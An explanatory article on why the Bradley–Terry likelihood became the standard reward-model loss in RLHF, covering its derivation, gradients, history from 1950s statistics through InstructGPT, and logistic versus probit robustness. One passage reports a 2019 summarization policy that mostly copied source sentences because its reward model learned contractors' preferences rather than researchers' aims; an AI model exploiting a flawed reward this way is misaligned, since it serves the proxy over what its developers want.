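# Why the Bradley–Terry likelihood became the standard loss for training reward models

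## What is the Bradley–Terry loss, and how does it train a reward model?

The Bradley–Terry loss is a formula for turning choices between pairs of things into numerical scores. In artificial intelligence, it is mainly used to train reward models. A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number, meant to track how much people prefer the response. Developers use that number to improve language models through reinforcement learning, in which a system produces outputs, receives a reward for each and shifts towards outputs with higher rewards. A chess program can take its reward from the result of the game, but nobody has a formula for the reward due to a good summary or a tactful answer, so developers learn one from human judgments. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

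The loss is named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published their model of paired comparisons in 1952. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025) calls it the standard objective for training reward models on pairs of responses.

### Why people compare outputs

In most RLHF work, a person sees two outputs and picks the better one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari players this way in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They showed people pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and contractors answered the average query in three to five seconds. They found that in some domains people could compare clips more easily than score them, and that the comparisons were just as useful for learning. With text, choosing between two answers is also often much easier than writing an ideal one,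 as Liu, Shi and Sun note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey for statisticians.

Scores also require people to agree on what the numbers mean. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a public website where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better one. The site collects votes because it is hard to hold a large crowd to one grading rubric. Votes on the site also show that absolute standards can drift. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1,260,967 votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of chatbots whose versions never changed. The share of votes for "both are bad" averaged 17.1% and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger chatbot's share showed no trend in 2024, when most of the votes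 were cast. Experts seem to have the same trouble with scales. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of how experts judge paintings, five annotators agreed more when they compared pictures than when they scored them one at a time, on all five dimensions studied.

In principle, scores are more informative than comparisons, because you can work out which of two items is better from their accurate scores, but you can't work out their scores from a comparison. According to *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014), comparisons are better only when they are reliable enough to make up for the lost information. In its experiments, a single score was often much noisier than a single comparison.

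### From comparisons to a trained policy

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) set out the procedure clearly in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They wanted a language model that writes good summaries of Reddit posts. They started with one they had fine-tuned on human-written summaries, then took three steps.

1. **Collect comparisons.** For each post they sampled summaries from several sources and asked paid labelers to pick the better of two. The dataset they released holds 64,832 such comparisons.
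2. **Fit scores.** They took a copy of the fine-tuned model, added a final layer that outputs a single number, and adjusted the weights with the Bradley–Terry loss so that the summaries people preferred tended to score higher.
3. **Train the policy.** The policy is the model that writes the summaries. They trained it by reinforcement learning to write summaries that score well, with a penalty for straying from where it started.

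The penalty is part of the reward. For a prompt x and a response y, the policy receives

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

Here r is the reward model's score, π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives to the response, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability under the reference policy, the model they started from. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, which is why the term is called the KL penalty. A response that training has made ten times likelier than it was under the reference policy has 2.3β subtracted from its reward. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the term. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of output, and it keeps the policy close to the sort of text on which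 they trained the reward model. The reward model's scores are unreliable on text far from its training data.

A learned reward replaces human judges during policy training because reinforcement learning can need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which is too much for people to evaluate. With a learned reward, Christiano and colleagues needed human feedback on less than 1% of their agents' interactions.

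### The formula and the loss

Fitting scores to choices requires a rule that connects the two, and the rule has to allow for disagreement. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues report that their labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. A rule under which the higher-scoring response always wins would give many of those choices a probability of zero.

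Bradley and Terry gave each item a positive strength p and set

P(A preferred to B) = p_A / (p_A + p_B)

An item of strength 3 beats an item of strength 1 three times in four. A neural network can output negative numbers as well as positive ones, so reward modelers write each strength as the exponential of an unrestricted score, p = e^r. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^(r_A) then gives

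P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))) = σ(r_A − r_B)

σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at z = 0. Solving for the score difference gives r_A − r_B = log[P/(1 − P)], the log odds that a person prefers A. Equal scores mean even odds, and each extra unit of difference multiplies the odds by e, about 2.72.

The loss follows by maximum likelihood, the usual statistical method of choosing the parameters under which the observed data are most probable. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, goes through the algebra. If the comparisons are independent, the probability of the whole set of observed choices is the product of σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) over all the pairs. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum without moving its maximum. Changing the sign turns the maximum into a minimum.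 The loss for one comparison is therefore

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) = log(1 + e^(−(r_chosen − r_rejected)))

The margin is the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's score. Lambert's code implements the loss in one line. The plain Bradley–Terry loss uses only which response the annotator preferred, not how strongly. Annotators for *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) marked whether a response was slightly better, better or much better, but the loss treats all three the same.

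If a reward model gives response A a score of 1.0 and response B a score of 0.0, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that a person will prefer A with probability e/(e + 1), or about 0.73.

| The person chooses | Margin | Predicted probability of that choice | Loss | Gradient for A's score | Gradient for B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.731 | 0.313 | −0.269 | +0.269 |
| B | −1.0 | 0.269 | 1.313 | +0.731 | −0.731 |

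The gradient is the slope of the loss with respect to a score, and training moves each score in the opposite direction to its gradient. The gradient is σ(margin) − 1 for the chosen response and 1 − σ(margin) for the rejected one. If the model scores A one point above B and the person also prefers A, A's score rises a little and B's falls a little. If the person prefers B, the scores move towards each other, and the gradients are 2.72 times as large.

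The model gave B a 27% chance of being chosen, so one person choosing B is consistent with its scores. If 73 people in 100 choose A, the updates toward A and toward B cancel and the scores stay the same. If 90 in 100 choose A, the gap between the scores widens until it reaches log(0.9/0.1), about 2.2, where the predicted probability of A is also 0.9.

In a network, the two scores can't move independently, because both depend on the same weights. Xie and colleagues write the gradient for the weights as σ(margin) − 1 times the gradient of the score difference. The gradient of the score difference shrinks when the network represents the two responses almost identically, so a correct program and a copy with one fatal bug can produce a weak update even when the model ranks them in the wrong order. Xie and colleagues rescaled each pair to offset this effect and reported gains of over 5% on the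 reasoning portion of RewardBench, a common test for reward models.

### What the scores leave open

The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 100 to both scores in the example makes them 101 and 100, but the probability, loss and gradients stay the same. The same holds for any constant c, because (r_A + c) − (r_B + c) = r_A − r_B. The constant can even change from prompt to prompt, because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) proves this. Preference data of this kind can therefore teach only how two responses to one prompt differ, so a poem that scores 3 is not necessarily better than a piece of tax advice that scores 2. *Poolwise* (2026) explains that a loss fitted directly to human ratings also determines the absolute level of the scores, because it penalizes any shift away from the average rating for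 a prompt.

Developers usually set the level by hand. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero, and Ouyang and colleagues did the same with their labelers' demonstrations. A single shift cannot align the levels of different prompts. Shifting the rewards by a different amount for each prompt leaves the Bradley–Terry loss unchanged, but it can change the updates during policy training with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm both teams used. GRPO, a newer algorithm, avoids this problem by standardizing the rewards within each group of responses to the same prompt, as *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) notes.

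Multiplying the scores does change the predicted probability. Doubling scores of 1.0 and 0.0 to 2.0 and 0.0 raises it from 0.73 to 0.88. The logistic curve, which is a modeling choice, sets the unit of the scores.

The link function is the curve that turns a score difference into a probability, though many statistics books use the name for the inverse of that curve. In *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) put the main candidates into one equation, which sets some function of the choice probability equal to the difference between two strengths. Using the log odds as that function gives the Bradley–Terry model, while using the inverse of the cumulative normal curve gives the Thurstone or probit model, which grew out of work by the psychologist Louis Thurstone in the 1920s.

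Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, explain what each curve assumes about annotators. Every response has a fixed true value, each annotator adds a personal bias to it, and the annotator picks the response with the higher total. Choices follow the Bradley–Terry model if the difference between the two biases has a logistic distribution, and the probit model if it has a normal distribution. At a score difference of 1, the logistic curve gives a probability of 0.73 and the standard normal curve gives 0.84. This gap is partly due to the scale of the scores, since a probit model also predicts 0.73 when the two scores are 0.62 apart.

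### Rating items and predicting scores

The Bradley–Terry model began as a way to rate competitors. Ernst Zermelo developed it for chess in 1928, well before Bradley and Terry rediscovered it, and the Elo ratings that chess players use today are closely related. For rating, each player has a separate parameter, estimated from a long record of games. Chatbot Arena rates chatbots in the same way, with one coefficient for each. Sun and colleagues count 130 chatbots and more than 1.7 million comparisons there, so each chatbot took part in over 26,000 comparisons on average.

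In a typical reward-model dataset, each response appears in only one comparison, so N responses come with N/2 comparisons. Sun and colleagues compare this with the theoretical minimum for estimating N separate scores from random pairings, which is on the order of N log N. A dataset of 100,000 responses would have 50,000 comparisons, while the minimum would be about a million.

Fitting a separate score to each response would fail. According to Hamilton and colleagues, the estimates are finite only if, however the items are divided into two groups, some item in each group has beaten some item in the other. If a response wins its only comparison, maximum likelihood would raise its score and lower its rival's without limit. Even good estimates for the responses already compared would be of little use in policy training, because the policy keeps writing new responses that no one has compared.

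The score can be computed from the response's text, much as sports analysts estimate a new team's strength from its line-up or budget. If the score is a weighted sum of the response's features, the Bradley–Terry loss reduces to ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features, an extension that dates from 1973. A reward model replaces the hand-picked features with a language model's internal representation, and because the weights are shared, what it learns from one pair carries over to others.

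Sun and colleagues prove that, under smoothness assumptions, the predictions of a network trained this way on fixed text features converge to the true choice probabilities as the data grow. The convergence rate they guarantee slows as the number of features rises, and language models use thousands, so the theorem supports the method more strongly with unlimited data than with datasets of realistic size.

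InstructGPT is a partial exception to the rule of one comparison per response. Ouyang and colleagues asked labelers to rank four to nine responses to each prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. These pairs are far from independent, and when the team shuffled them into the dataset as separate examples, the reward model overfitted within a single pass. Processing all the pairs from one prompt together prevented this. The team also trained reward models on four groups of labelers and tested them on a fifth. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labelers in the training groups and 69.6% of those made by the held-out group, close to the rate at which the labelers agreed with one another.

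## How did the loss pass from statistics into language-model training?

The logistic rule for paired choices is much older than machine learning. Zermelo published it in 1929 as a way to rate chess players in tournaments where some pairs had never met, and Bradley and Terry wanted it for experiments in which judges compare items two at a time. Thurstone's normal-curve model came from a related problem in psychology, how to place things on a numerical scale when people can only compare them. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce extended the rule to any number of options:

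P(i chosen) = p_i / (p_1 + p_2 + … + p_n)

Under Luce's rule, a person choosing among options with strengths 3, 1 and 1 picks the first 60% of the time. If each strength is the exponential of a score, the rule becomes the softmax, the function that neural networks use to turn scores into probabilities when they classify images or predict the next word. With two options, the softmax is the Bradley–Terry formula. A machine-learning researcher could therefore write down the Bradley–Terry loss without having read the statistics literature.

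### Preference learning before 2017

Two of the closest forerunners of reward modeling used the normal curve. Chu and Ghahramani (2005), in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, wanted to learn a hidden value f for each item from statements that one item is better than another. They started with a person who never errs and always prefers the item with the higher value. To allow for mistakes, they added independent normal noise with variance σ² to each value. The difference between two such noises has variance 2σ², so

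P(v preferred to u) = Φ((f(v) − f(u)) / (√2 σ))

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. This is the probit model, and the loss for one comparison is −ln Φ of the scaled difference. They introduced the normal noise as an assumption and added in a footnote that, in principle, any other distribution would do. Their method also relied on a Gaussian process, a way of estimating an unknown function by treating its values as draws from one large normal distribution. The cost of that calculation grows with the cube of the number of items, so doubling the items multiplies the work by eight.

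In 2012, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli applied comparisons to the control of simulated machines, including a bicycle, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*. Their program showed an expert two short runs from the same starting state, and the expert said which looked more like the desired behavior. They assumed that the expert has a target policy in mind and measures how far each run departs from it. If run i is closer to the target than run j by an amount f, the expert prefers i with probability Φ(f/σ), where σ sets the amount of noise. This is again a probit model, borrowed from earlier work. They wrote that they included noise because experts make mistakes when two runs are hard to tell apart. The "expert" in their experiments was a program that drew its answers from the same model, so the results could not show whether real people err this way.

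The logistic version entered machine learning through web search. In 2005, researchers at Microsoft led by Chris Burges introduced RankNet, a neural network that scores how well a document answers a search query. They trained it on pairs of documents returned for the same query. The difference between the two scores went through the logistic function to give a probability, and the loss was the cross-entropy between that probability and the judge's verdict. For a pair in which the judge ranked A above B, this comes to

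loss = log(1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B)))

which is the Bradley–Terry loss. RankNet has the structure of a reward model, with a query in place of the prompt and a document in place of the response.

### Robots and Atari games, 2017

Christiano and colleagues credit Wilson and colleagues with the way they put questions to people, but they replaced the normal curve with the logistic one. They also dropped the idea of a target policy and trained a neural network to predict a reward for every step the agent takes. The human judges a whole clip, so the model adds up the predicted rewards over the clip. If R₁ and R₂ are the totals for two clips,

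P(clip 1 preferred) = e^(R₁) / (e^(R₁) + e^(R₂)) = σ(R₁ − R₂)

If each clip lasts 25 steps and the first earns an average of 0.04 more per step, the totals differ by 1 and the model predicts that people will choose the first clip 73% of the time. The network learns from many such choices how much each step contributes, which gives the agent a reward at every step. Adding the rewards without weighting them implies that viewers don't care when in a clip something happens. Christiano and colleagues note this in a footnote and add that weighting the steps by time would also be reasonable.

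Short clips made the method practical. Earlier work had asked people to compare whole runs. Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons with less than ten times the human effort. Longer clips gave more information per clip but less per frame, and very short ones wasted time because viewers first had to work out what was going on. The team therefore tried to choose the shortest clips for which viewing time was still proportional to length.

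"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" justifies the formula in one paragraph. It treats the reward as a hidden factor that explains people's judgments, assumes that the probability of a choice depends exponentially on it, and cites as precedents the Bradley–Terry model, the Luce–Shepard choice rule (Luce's formula, which the paper also traces to the psychologist Roger Shepard) and the Elo ratings used in chess. On the usual Elo scale, a player who is 400 points ahead has odds of ten to one, so one unit of reward corresponds to about 174 Elo points. The citations show that the formula was respectable, but they are not evidence that people watching a simulated robot err according to a logistic curve, and none of the variations tested in the paper used a different curve.

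Many of the experiments could not have tested the logistic curve anyway, because the team often saved human time by replacing the human with a program that knew the true reward and always preferred the clip with more of it. The logistic model assumes noisy choices, so it was wrong about these, yet training worked. With 700 labels per task, the agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on the simulated robots, and with 1,400 they did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. Labels from real people were between half as efficient as the program's and equally efficient, depending on the task. One robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour to collect. These results are good evidence that comparisons carry enough information to train an agent, but weak evidence for or against the curve.

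**Ties and random answers.** People could also answer that two clips were equally good or that they could not compare them. The team discarded the pairs that people could not compare and counted a tie as half a vote for each clip:

loss = −½ log σ(R₁ − R₂) − ½ log σ(R₂ − R₁)

This is smallest when the totals are equal, so a tie pulls the two totals together.

The team also changed the formula to allow for carelessness. They assumed that 10% of the time a person answers at random, which turns the predicted probability into

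P(clip 1 preferred) = 0.9 σ(R₁ − R₂) + 0.05

The prediction always stays between 5% and 95%. They added the 10% term because people have some constant chance of error, which doesn't shrink to zero as the difference between the clips becomes extreme. Under the plain logistic model that chance does shrink to zero, so a single mistake on an obvious pair can have a large effect on training. The table shows the loss for one comparison, and how strongly it pushes the margin upward, with and without the 10% term.

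| Margin | Plain loss | Loss with the 10% term | Plain gradient | Gradient with the 10% term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| −1 | 1.31 | 1.23 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| −3 | 3.05 | 2.38 | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| −6 | 6.00 | 2.95 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

The two versions behave similarly for ordinary disagreements. When the model is very confident and the label contradicts it, the plain loss corrects the scores at nearly full strength, while the version with the 10% term hardly changes them. The term also changes what the scores mean. If people choose one clip 90% of the time, the plain model puts the clips' total scores 2.2 apart, and the 10% version puts them 2.8 apart because it treats some of the dissenting answers as careless mistakes.

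Christiano and colleagues report that the term helped in early experiments. They did not remove it in any of the six variations they tested in detail, which included choosing the queries at random and training one network instead of several, so there is no published figure for how much it contributed.

One of the six variations tested whether comparisons work better than scores. The program that knew the true reward supplied the total for each clip, and the team fitted the network to these totals by least squares instead of to comparisons. On the simulated robots, comparisons worked much better. The team thinks this is probably because the size of the rewards varies a great deal, which makes the totals hard to predict, whereas a comparison requires only the right order. On Atari they had clipped the rewards, so the network in effect predicted only their sign. The two methods gave significantly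 different results there, but neither was consistently better.

The team collected comparisons mainly because people's numerical scores are noisy. This test used exact totals, so it isolates a different advantage of comparisons, which would remain even if people could score perfectly.

### Language models, 2019 to 2022

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, moved the method to text at OpenAI, with Christiano among the authors. They started with a version of GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, and trained it to continue stories in a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style and to summarize news articles and Reddit posts. A contractor saw four outputs for each prompt and picked the best. Four options spread the cost of reading the prompt over more outputs. The loss was the negative logarithm of Luce's rule:

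loss = −log[e^(r_b) / (e^(r_1) + e^(r_2) + e^(r_3) + e^(r_4))]

where b is the output that the person picked. An output one point ahead of three equal rivals has a 48% chance of being picked, compared with 73% against a single rival.

The team had first tried ratings from 1 to 10 but ran into several problems. Two good raters often used the scale differently, so the ratings had to be normalized before the team could combine them. Ratings tended to bunch on a few values, such as 7 and 8, so a careless worker could pass the quality checks with a simple strategy. Scores drifted during training as raters adjusted to the model's changing outputs. Synthetic experiments suggested that comparisons were almost as useful as absolute numbers, and the team switched to comparisons.

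These are good reasons to ask people for choices, but they don't determine which curve should connect the choices to the scores. Ziegler and colleagues introduce the softmax without arguing for it. Their loss also omits the 10% term, although their data was much noisier than a 10% error rate would suggest. When two of the authors judged the same set of four outputs, they picked the same one about 60% of the time. Two contractors agreed 38% of the time on cheerful continuations and 46% on Reddit summaries, where random picking would give 25%.

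On style, the model was trained on 5,000 human choices, and people preferred its cheerful continuations to the original model's 88% of the time. On summaries, a model trained on 60,000 labels mostly copied sentences from the source. Contractors preferred its Reddit summaries to the human-written ones 96% of the time, possibly because copied sentences were quick to check for accuracy. The reward model had learned the contractors' preferences, which differed from what the researchers wanted.

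In response, Stiennon and colleagues collected labels in large batches instead of continuously, answered labelers' questions in a shared chat room, and gave them regular feedback. The labelers then agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with one another (73%).

They also went back to pairs, which turns the four-way softmax into the plain Bradley–Terry loss. They credit the approach to learning to rank, the branch of information retrieval that includes RankNet, and cite a textbook on the subject along with work that trained search engines on explicit relevance judgments and on users' clicks. They describe the score a little loosely, saying that the model predicts the log odds that a summary is the better one, when only the difference between two scores has that meaning.

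Stiennon and colleagues cite recent research on evaluating chatbots to support their choice of comparisons over ratings. They still had labelers rate news summaries on a seven-point scale, because their models' summaries were about half as long as those of the other models they wanted to evaluate, which made direct comparisons difficult.

The work gave other developers a strong reason to copy the method. People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger trained only to imitate human summaries. The reward model also seemed close to the limit of its data. On news articles, which were not in its training data, the larger version agreed with labelers 66.5% of the time, while labelers agreed with one another 66.9% of the time.

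Figures like these gave nobody a reason to question the loss, but accuracy measures only how often the preferred response gets the higher score. A reward model could rank every pair correctly and still be far off in predicting how often people would choose the preferred response.

In 2021 the AI company Anthropic adopted the same loss for what it called preference models. Its researchers wrote it as log(1 + e^(r_bad − r_good)) and cited Christiano and colleagues. They acknowledged that it was not the most natural choice for all their data. When an answer is simply right or wrong, they wrote, it would be better to predict whether each answer is correct. When one of several options is right, it might be better to maximize that option's probability among all of them. They used the pairwise loss throughout because they were mainly interested in human preferences and because a single format made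 it easier to study how training on one kind of data carried over to another.

Anthropic researchers trained reward models on millions of pairs from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia before moving to smaller sets of human judgments, which reduced the amount of human data they needed. They also used the Bradley–Terry loss to rate their own chatbots on the Elo scale, from about 6,000 comparisons.

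In one experiment, the researchers tested several versions of each computer program, paired the versions that passed with the ones that failed, and trained a preference model on the pairs. The preference model was not much better at picking out working programs than a model trained to imitate correct ones. But preference models did far better than imitation on tasks where quality comes in degrees, such as summarization.

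InstructGPT, in 2022, brought the loss to a general-purpose assistant. Its labelers ranked several responses at once because that was a faster way to collect comparisons. The loss averages over all the pairs from one prompt:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log σ(r_preferred − r_other), with N = K(K − 1)/2 pairs for K responses

The team processed all of a prompt's pairs together to prevent overfitting. This also saved computation, because the network has to read each response only once. Nine responses yield 36 pairs but take only nine passes.

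Luce's rule can also be applied to a whole ranking. Under the resulting Plackett–Luce model, a person picks the best response from the set, then the best of those that remain, and so on, and the probability of the ranking is the product of the probabilities of these choices. If four responses have equal scores, each of the 24 possible rankings has a probability of 1/24. Treating the ranking as six independent comparisons gives it a probability of 1/64, because the comparisons have 64 possible outcomes. The other 40 outcomes contain cycles, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, which a ranking can never produce. The InstructGPT loss is therefore a simpler objective built from Bradley–Terry's pairwise terms, rather than the exact likelihood of a ranking under Plackett–Luce, which extends their formula. Dividing by the number of pairs at least stops a prompt with nine responses from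 counting six times as much as a prompt with four.

Like Stiennon and colleagues, the team reported how often the reward model predicted the labelers' choices. The team had about 40 contractors but, to save money, collected only one answer for most comparisons. A single answer doesn't show whether 60% or 95% of people would have given the same one, so such data provides no direct check on the probabilities the model assigns.

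### What dropped out on the way

The loss became simpler as its use shifted from robots to chatbots. Only the first of the five projects from 2017 to 2022 cites Bradley and Terry.

| Project | Judgment requested | Source credited | Random answers allowed for | Scores before policy training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Better of two clips, or a tie | Bradley–Terry, Luce–Shepard, Elo | 10% | Mean zero, fixed spread |
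| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | Best of four texts | Christiano and colleagues | None | Mean zero, variance one |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Better of two summaries | Learning to rank | None | Human-written summaries average zero |
| Anthropic, 2021 | Better of two texts | Christiano and colleagues | None | No policy training |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Ranking of four to nine responses | Stiennon and colleagues | None | Labelers' demonstrations average zero |

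The missing error term matters more than the missing citation. Labelers still gave random answers when the data changed from clips to text, and the contractors' low agreement in 2019 suggests that they did so more often. None of the later projects gives a reason for leaving the term out. Later teams may have copied the basic formula without its adjustments, one of which was the error term. Another possibility is that noise in text comparisons comes mostly from close calls and differences in taste, which the logistic curve can already account for, rather than from mistakes on obvious pairs. Nobody in this line of work published the experiment that would decide between these explanations.

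Language-model training also dropped the sum over time steps. Christiano and colleagues needed a reward for each moment of a game, whereas a reward model for text gives one score to the finished response. The published formulas, at least, dropped ties too. Language-model training also dropped the group of three networks that Christiano and colleagues had trained on different samples of the data. They had averaged the networks' predictions and chosen new questions where the networks disagreed most, but in their own tests, choosing questions this way hurt performance on some tasks.

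The last column of the table shows that in 2017 and 2019 the teams rescaled the rewards to a fixed spread before training the policy, which removed the unit that the logistic curve gives to the scores. From 2020 they only shifted the scores, so the unit carried over into the policy's reward, where the KL penalty is subtracted from the score. One extra point of score now offsets the penalty for a rise of 1/β in the logarithm of a response's probability relative to the reference policy. If a different curve had produced scores twice as large, the same β would have held the policy back half as much. The curve had mattered mostly for fitting choices, but from then on it also affected how far the policy moves, although a developer can always compensate by changing β.

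### Standing in 2025 and 2026

Later work, including direct preference optimization (DPO), brought the name Bradley–Terry back into common use. DPO, a 2023 method that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, starts its derivation from the Bradley–Terry model. In 2025, Xie and colleagues called the loss the standard objective for pairwise reward models without defending the claim. Lambert's 2026 textbook derives the loss from the Bradley–Terry model and maximum likelihood, so new researchers now learn the statistical origin that most early language-model papers left out.

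A growing share of training uses no learned reward model. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released a model called R1 in January 2025 that learned to reason largely from problems with checkable answers. A program checked the model's final answers to mathematics problems or ran its code against tests, and the result became the reward. Because these answers are right or wrong, as in Anthropic's programming experiment, there is no need to estimate how many people would prefer them. For general requests, DeepSeek still used reward models trained on preference pairs.

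Language models also do some of the judging now. If a model picks the better of two responses, developers can fit a reward model to its choices as they would to a person's. Anthropic did this in 2022 with an AI system's comparisons of which of two responses was less harmful. If a model instead grades a single response against a written checklist and the grade serves as the reward, the Bradley–Terry loss does not apply because there are no comparisons to fit.

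Developers rarely publish how they divide training among these methods, so the fraction that still depends on the loss is hard to estimate. The requests people send to chatbots give a rough idea of where the loss is hard to replace. In the InstructGPT data, about 57% of the prompts were for open-ended writing and brainstorming, and about 18% were for question answering and classification. A program can often check the answer to a factual question, but a short story has no correct answer to check against, so its reward has to come from a person's or a model's judgment.

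## What does the logistic form make easier to compute?

Most teams that adopted the logistic curve did not argue for it, and the reason textbooks give is convenience. The economist Train (2010), in *Logit*, attributes the logistic choice model's popularity to its probabilities, which are easy to interpret and have a closed form, meaning a short formula gives them exactly. The expression p_A/(p_A + p_B) takes one addition and one division. Hamilton and colleagues show that no formula with fewer operations gives equal items even odds while letting a vastly stronger item win almost every time. Mattos and Ramos (2021), in *Bayesian Paired Comparison with the bpcs package*, chose the Bradley–Terry model for their software partly because it is easier to compute than Thurstone's and partly because behavioral researchers already used it widely.

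The normal curve also turns scores into choice probabilities, so a convenience favors the logistic curve only if a probit loss lacks it.

### One line of code

The Bradley–Terry loss is binary cross-entropy, the standard loss for yes-or-no classifiers. The margin is the classifier's raw output, and the correct label is always "yes". *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) treats reward modeling as classification over pairs, which makes the logistic loss one choice among several.

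A probit loss takes one line of code, just like the logistic loss in Lambert's textbook. The deep-learning libraries PyTorch and JAX both have a function, log_ndtr, that returns the logarithm of the area under the normal curve to the left of a given value. The two losses also run at about the same speed, because nearly all the computation goes into running a large network over the two responses.

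Cross-entropy also accepts targets between 0 and 1, which is useful when several people have judged a pair or when two items tie. Burges, Shaked and colleagues (2005), in *Learning to Rank using Gradient Descent*, the paper that introduced RankNet, wrote the loss for a score difference m and a target probability P as

loss = −P m + log(1 + e^m)

Setting P = ½ treats a tie as half a vote for each item, as Christiano and colleagues later did. When Burges and colleagues tested training on ties with artificial data, it changed the share of pairs ranked correctly by at most 0.2 percentage points. A probit loss can also take fractional targets, as −P log Φ(m) − (1 − P) log Φ(−m), but this formula doesn't simplify as the logistic one does.

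The logistic and probit losses are both convex in the margin m. The second derivative of the logistic loss is σ(m)(1 − σ(m)), which is always positive. The probit loss is convex because log Φ is concave, a property listed in the documentation for *log_normcdf* in CVXR, an R package for convex optimization. If the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, both losses are also convex in the weights, so any minimum that training reaches is a global minimum. A neural network's score is not linear in its weights, so a reward model loses this guarantee with either loss. A developer can recover it by freezing every layer except the last.

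**Stability.** A program that computes the probability first and then takes its logarithm fails at large margins. In single precision, a common number format that keeps about seven digits, e^(−m) becomes too large to store once the margin falls below about −89. The computed probability is then zero and the loss infinite. PyTorch's *BCEWithLogitsLoss* avoids this by merging the two steps. For a pair with margin m, the merged calculation amounts to

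log(1 + e^(−m)) = max(−m, 0) + log(1 + e^(−|m|))

The exponential on the right is never larger than 1, and a margin of −100 gives a loss of 100, as it should.

The direct calculation breaks down much sooner for the normal curve, at a margin of about −14 in single precision, because the curve's tail is so thin. It also fails for large positive margins. In an example from SciPy, a scientific library for Python, the logarithm at a margin of 9 should be about −1.1 × 10⁻¹⁹, but the direct calculation returns exactly zero, even in double precision. Avoiding these errors takes more than a single identity. An older copy of SciPy's code, Debian's *ndtr.c*, takes the logarithm directly for arguments above −20 and uses a series expansion at −20 and below. But developers who call the library function don't have to do this work themselves.

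### What a wrong label does

The two losses do differ in how hard they push on a pair that the model ranks the wrong way round. The size of the push on each score is the slope of the loss:

logistic: 1/(1 + e^m)  probit: φ(m)/Φ(m)

where φ is the bell-shaped normal density. At a margin of −3 the logistic slope is 0.95. For the probit loss, φ(−3) is 0.00443 and Φ(−3) is 0.00135, so the slope is 3.28.

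Much of this gap comes from a difference in scale. The standard normal curve is steeper than the logistic curve at zero (0.40 against 0.25), so a margin of 3 means much more confidence under the probit model. Replacing Φ(m) with Φ(0.627m) matches the slopes at zero. The loss gradient at a margin of −3 then has magnitude 0.627 × 0.0681/0.0301, or 1.42, about one and a half times the logistic value.

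| Margin | Logistic | Probit | Probit, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| −1 | 0.73 | 1.53 | 0.77 |
| −3 | 0.95 | 3.28 | 1.42 |
| −6 | 1.00 | 6.16 | 2.50 |
| −10 | 1.00 | 10.10 | 4.02 |

Rescaling shrinks the difference but can't remove it. The logistic push never exceeds 1, while the rescaled probit push keeps growing by about 0.39 for each extra point of error. This is because, for badly wrong pairs, the logistic loss becomes a straight line and the probit loss becomes a parabola, like squared error. Burges and colleagues noted in 2005 that a cost with a linear tail is likely to be more robust to noisy labels than a quadratic one. They were not discussing the probit loss, but the remark applies to it.

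Suppose a reward model scores the better of two responses 3 points higher, but an annotator mislabels the pair. Under the logistic loss, this pair pulls the scores together as strongly as 20 correctly labeled pairs with the same margin push them apart. Under the rescaled probit loss, it offsets 32 correct pairs. At a margin of 6, it offsets about 400 correct pairs under the logistic loss and 11,800 under the probit. A few labeling mistakes on obvious pairs would therefore do more damage to a probit reward model, which is the clearest practical advantage of the logistic loss for pairs.

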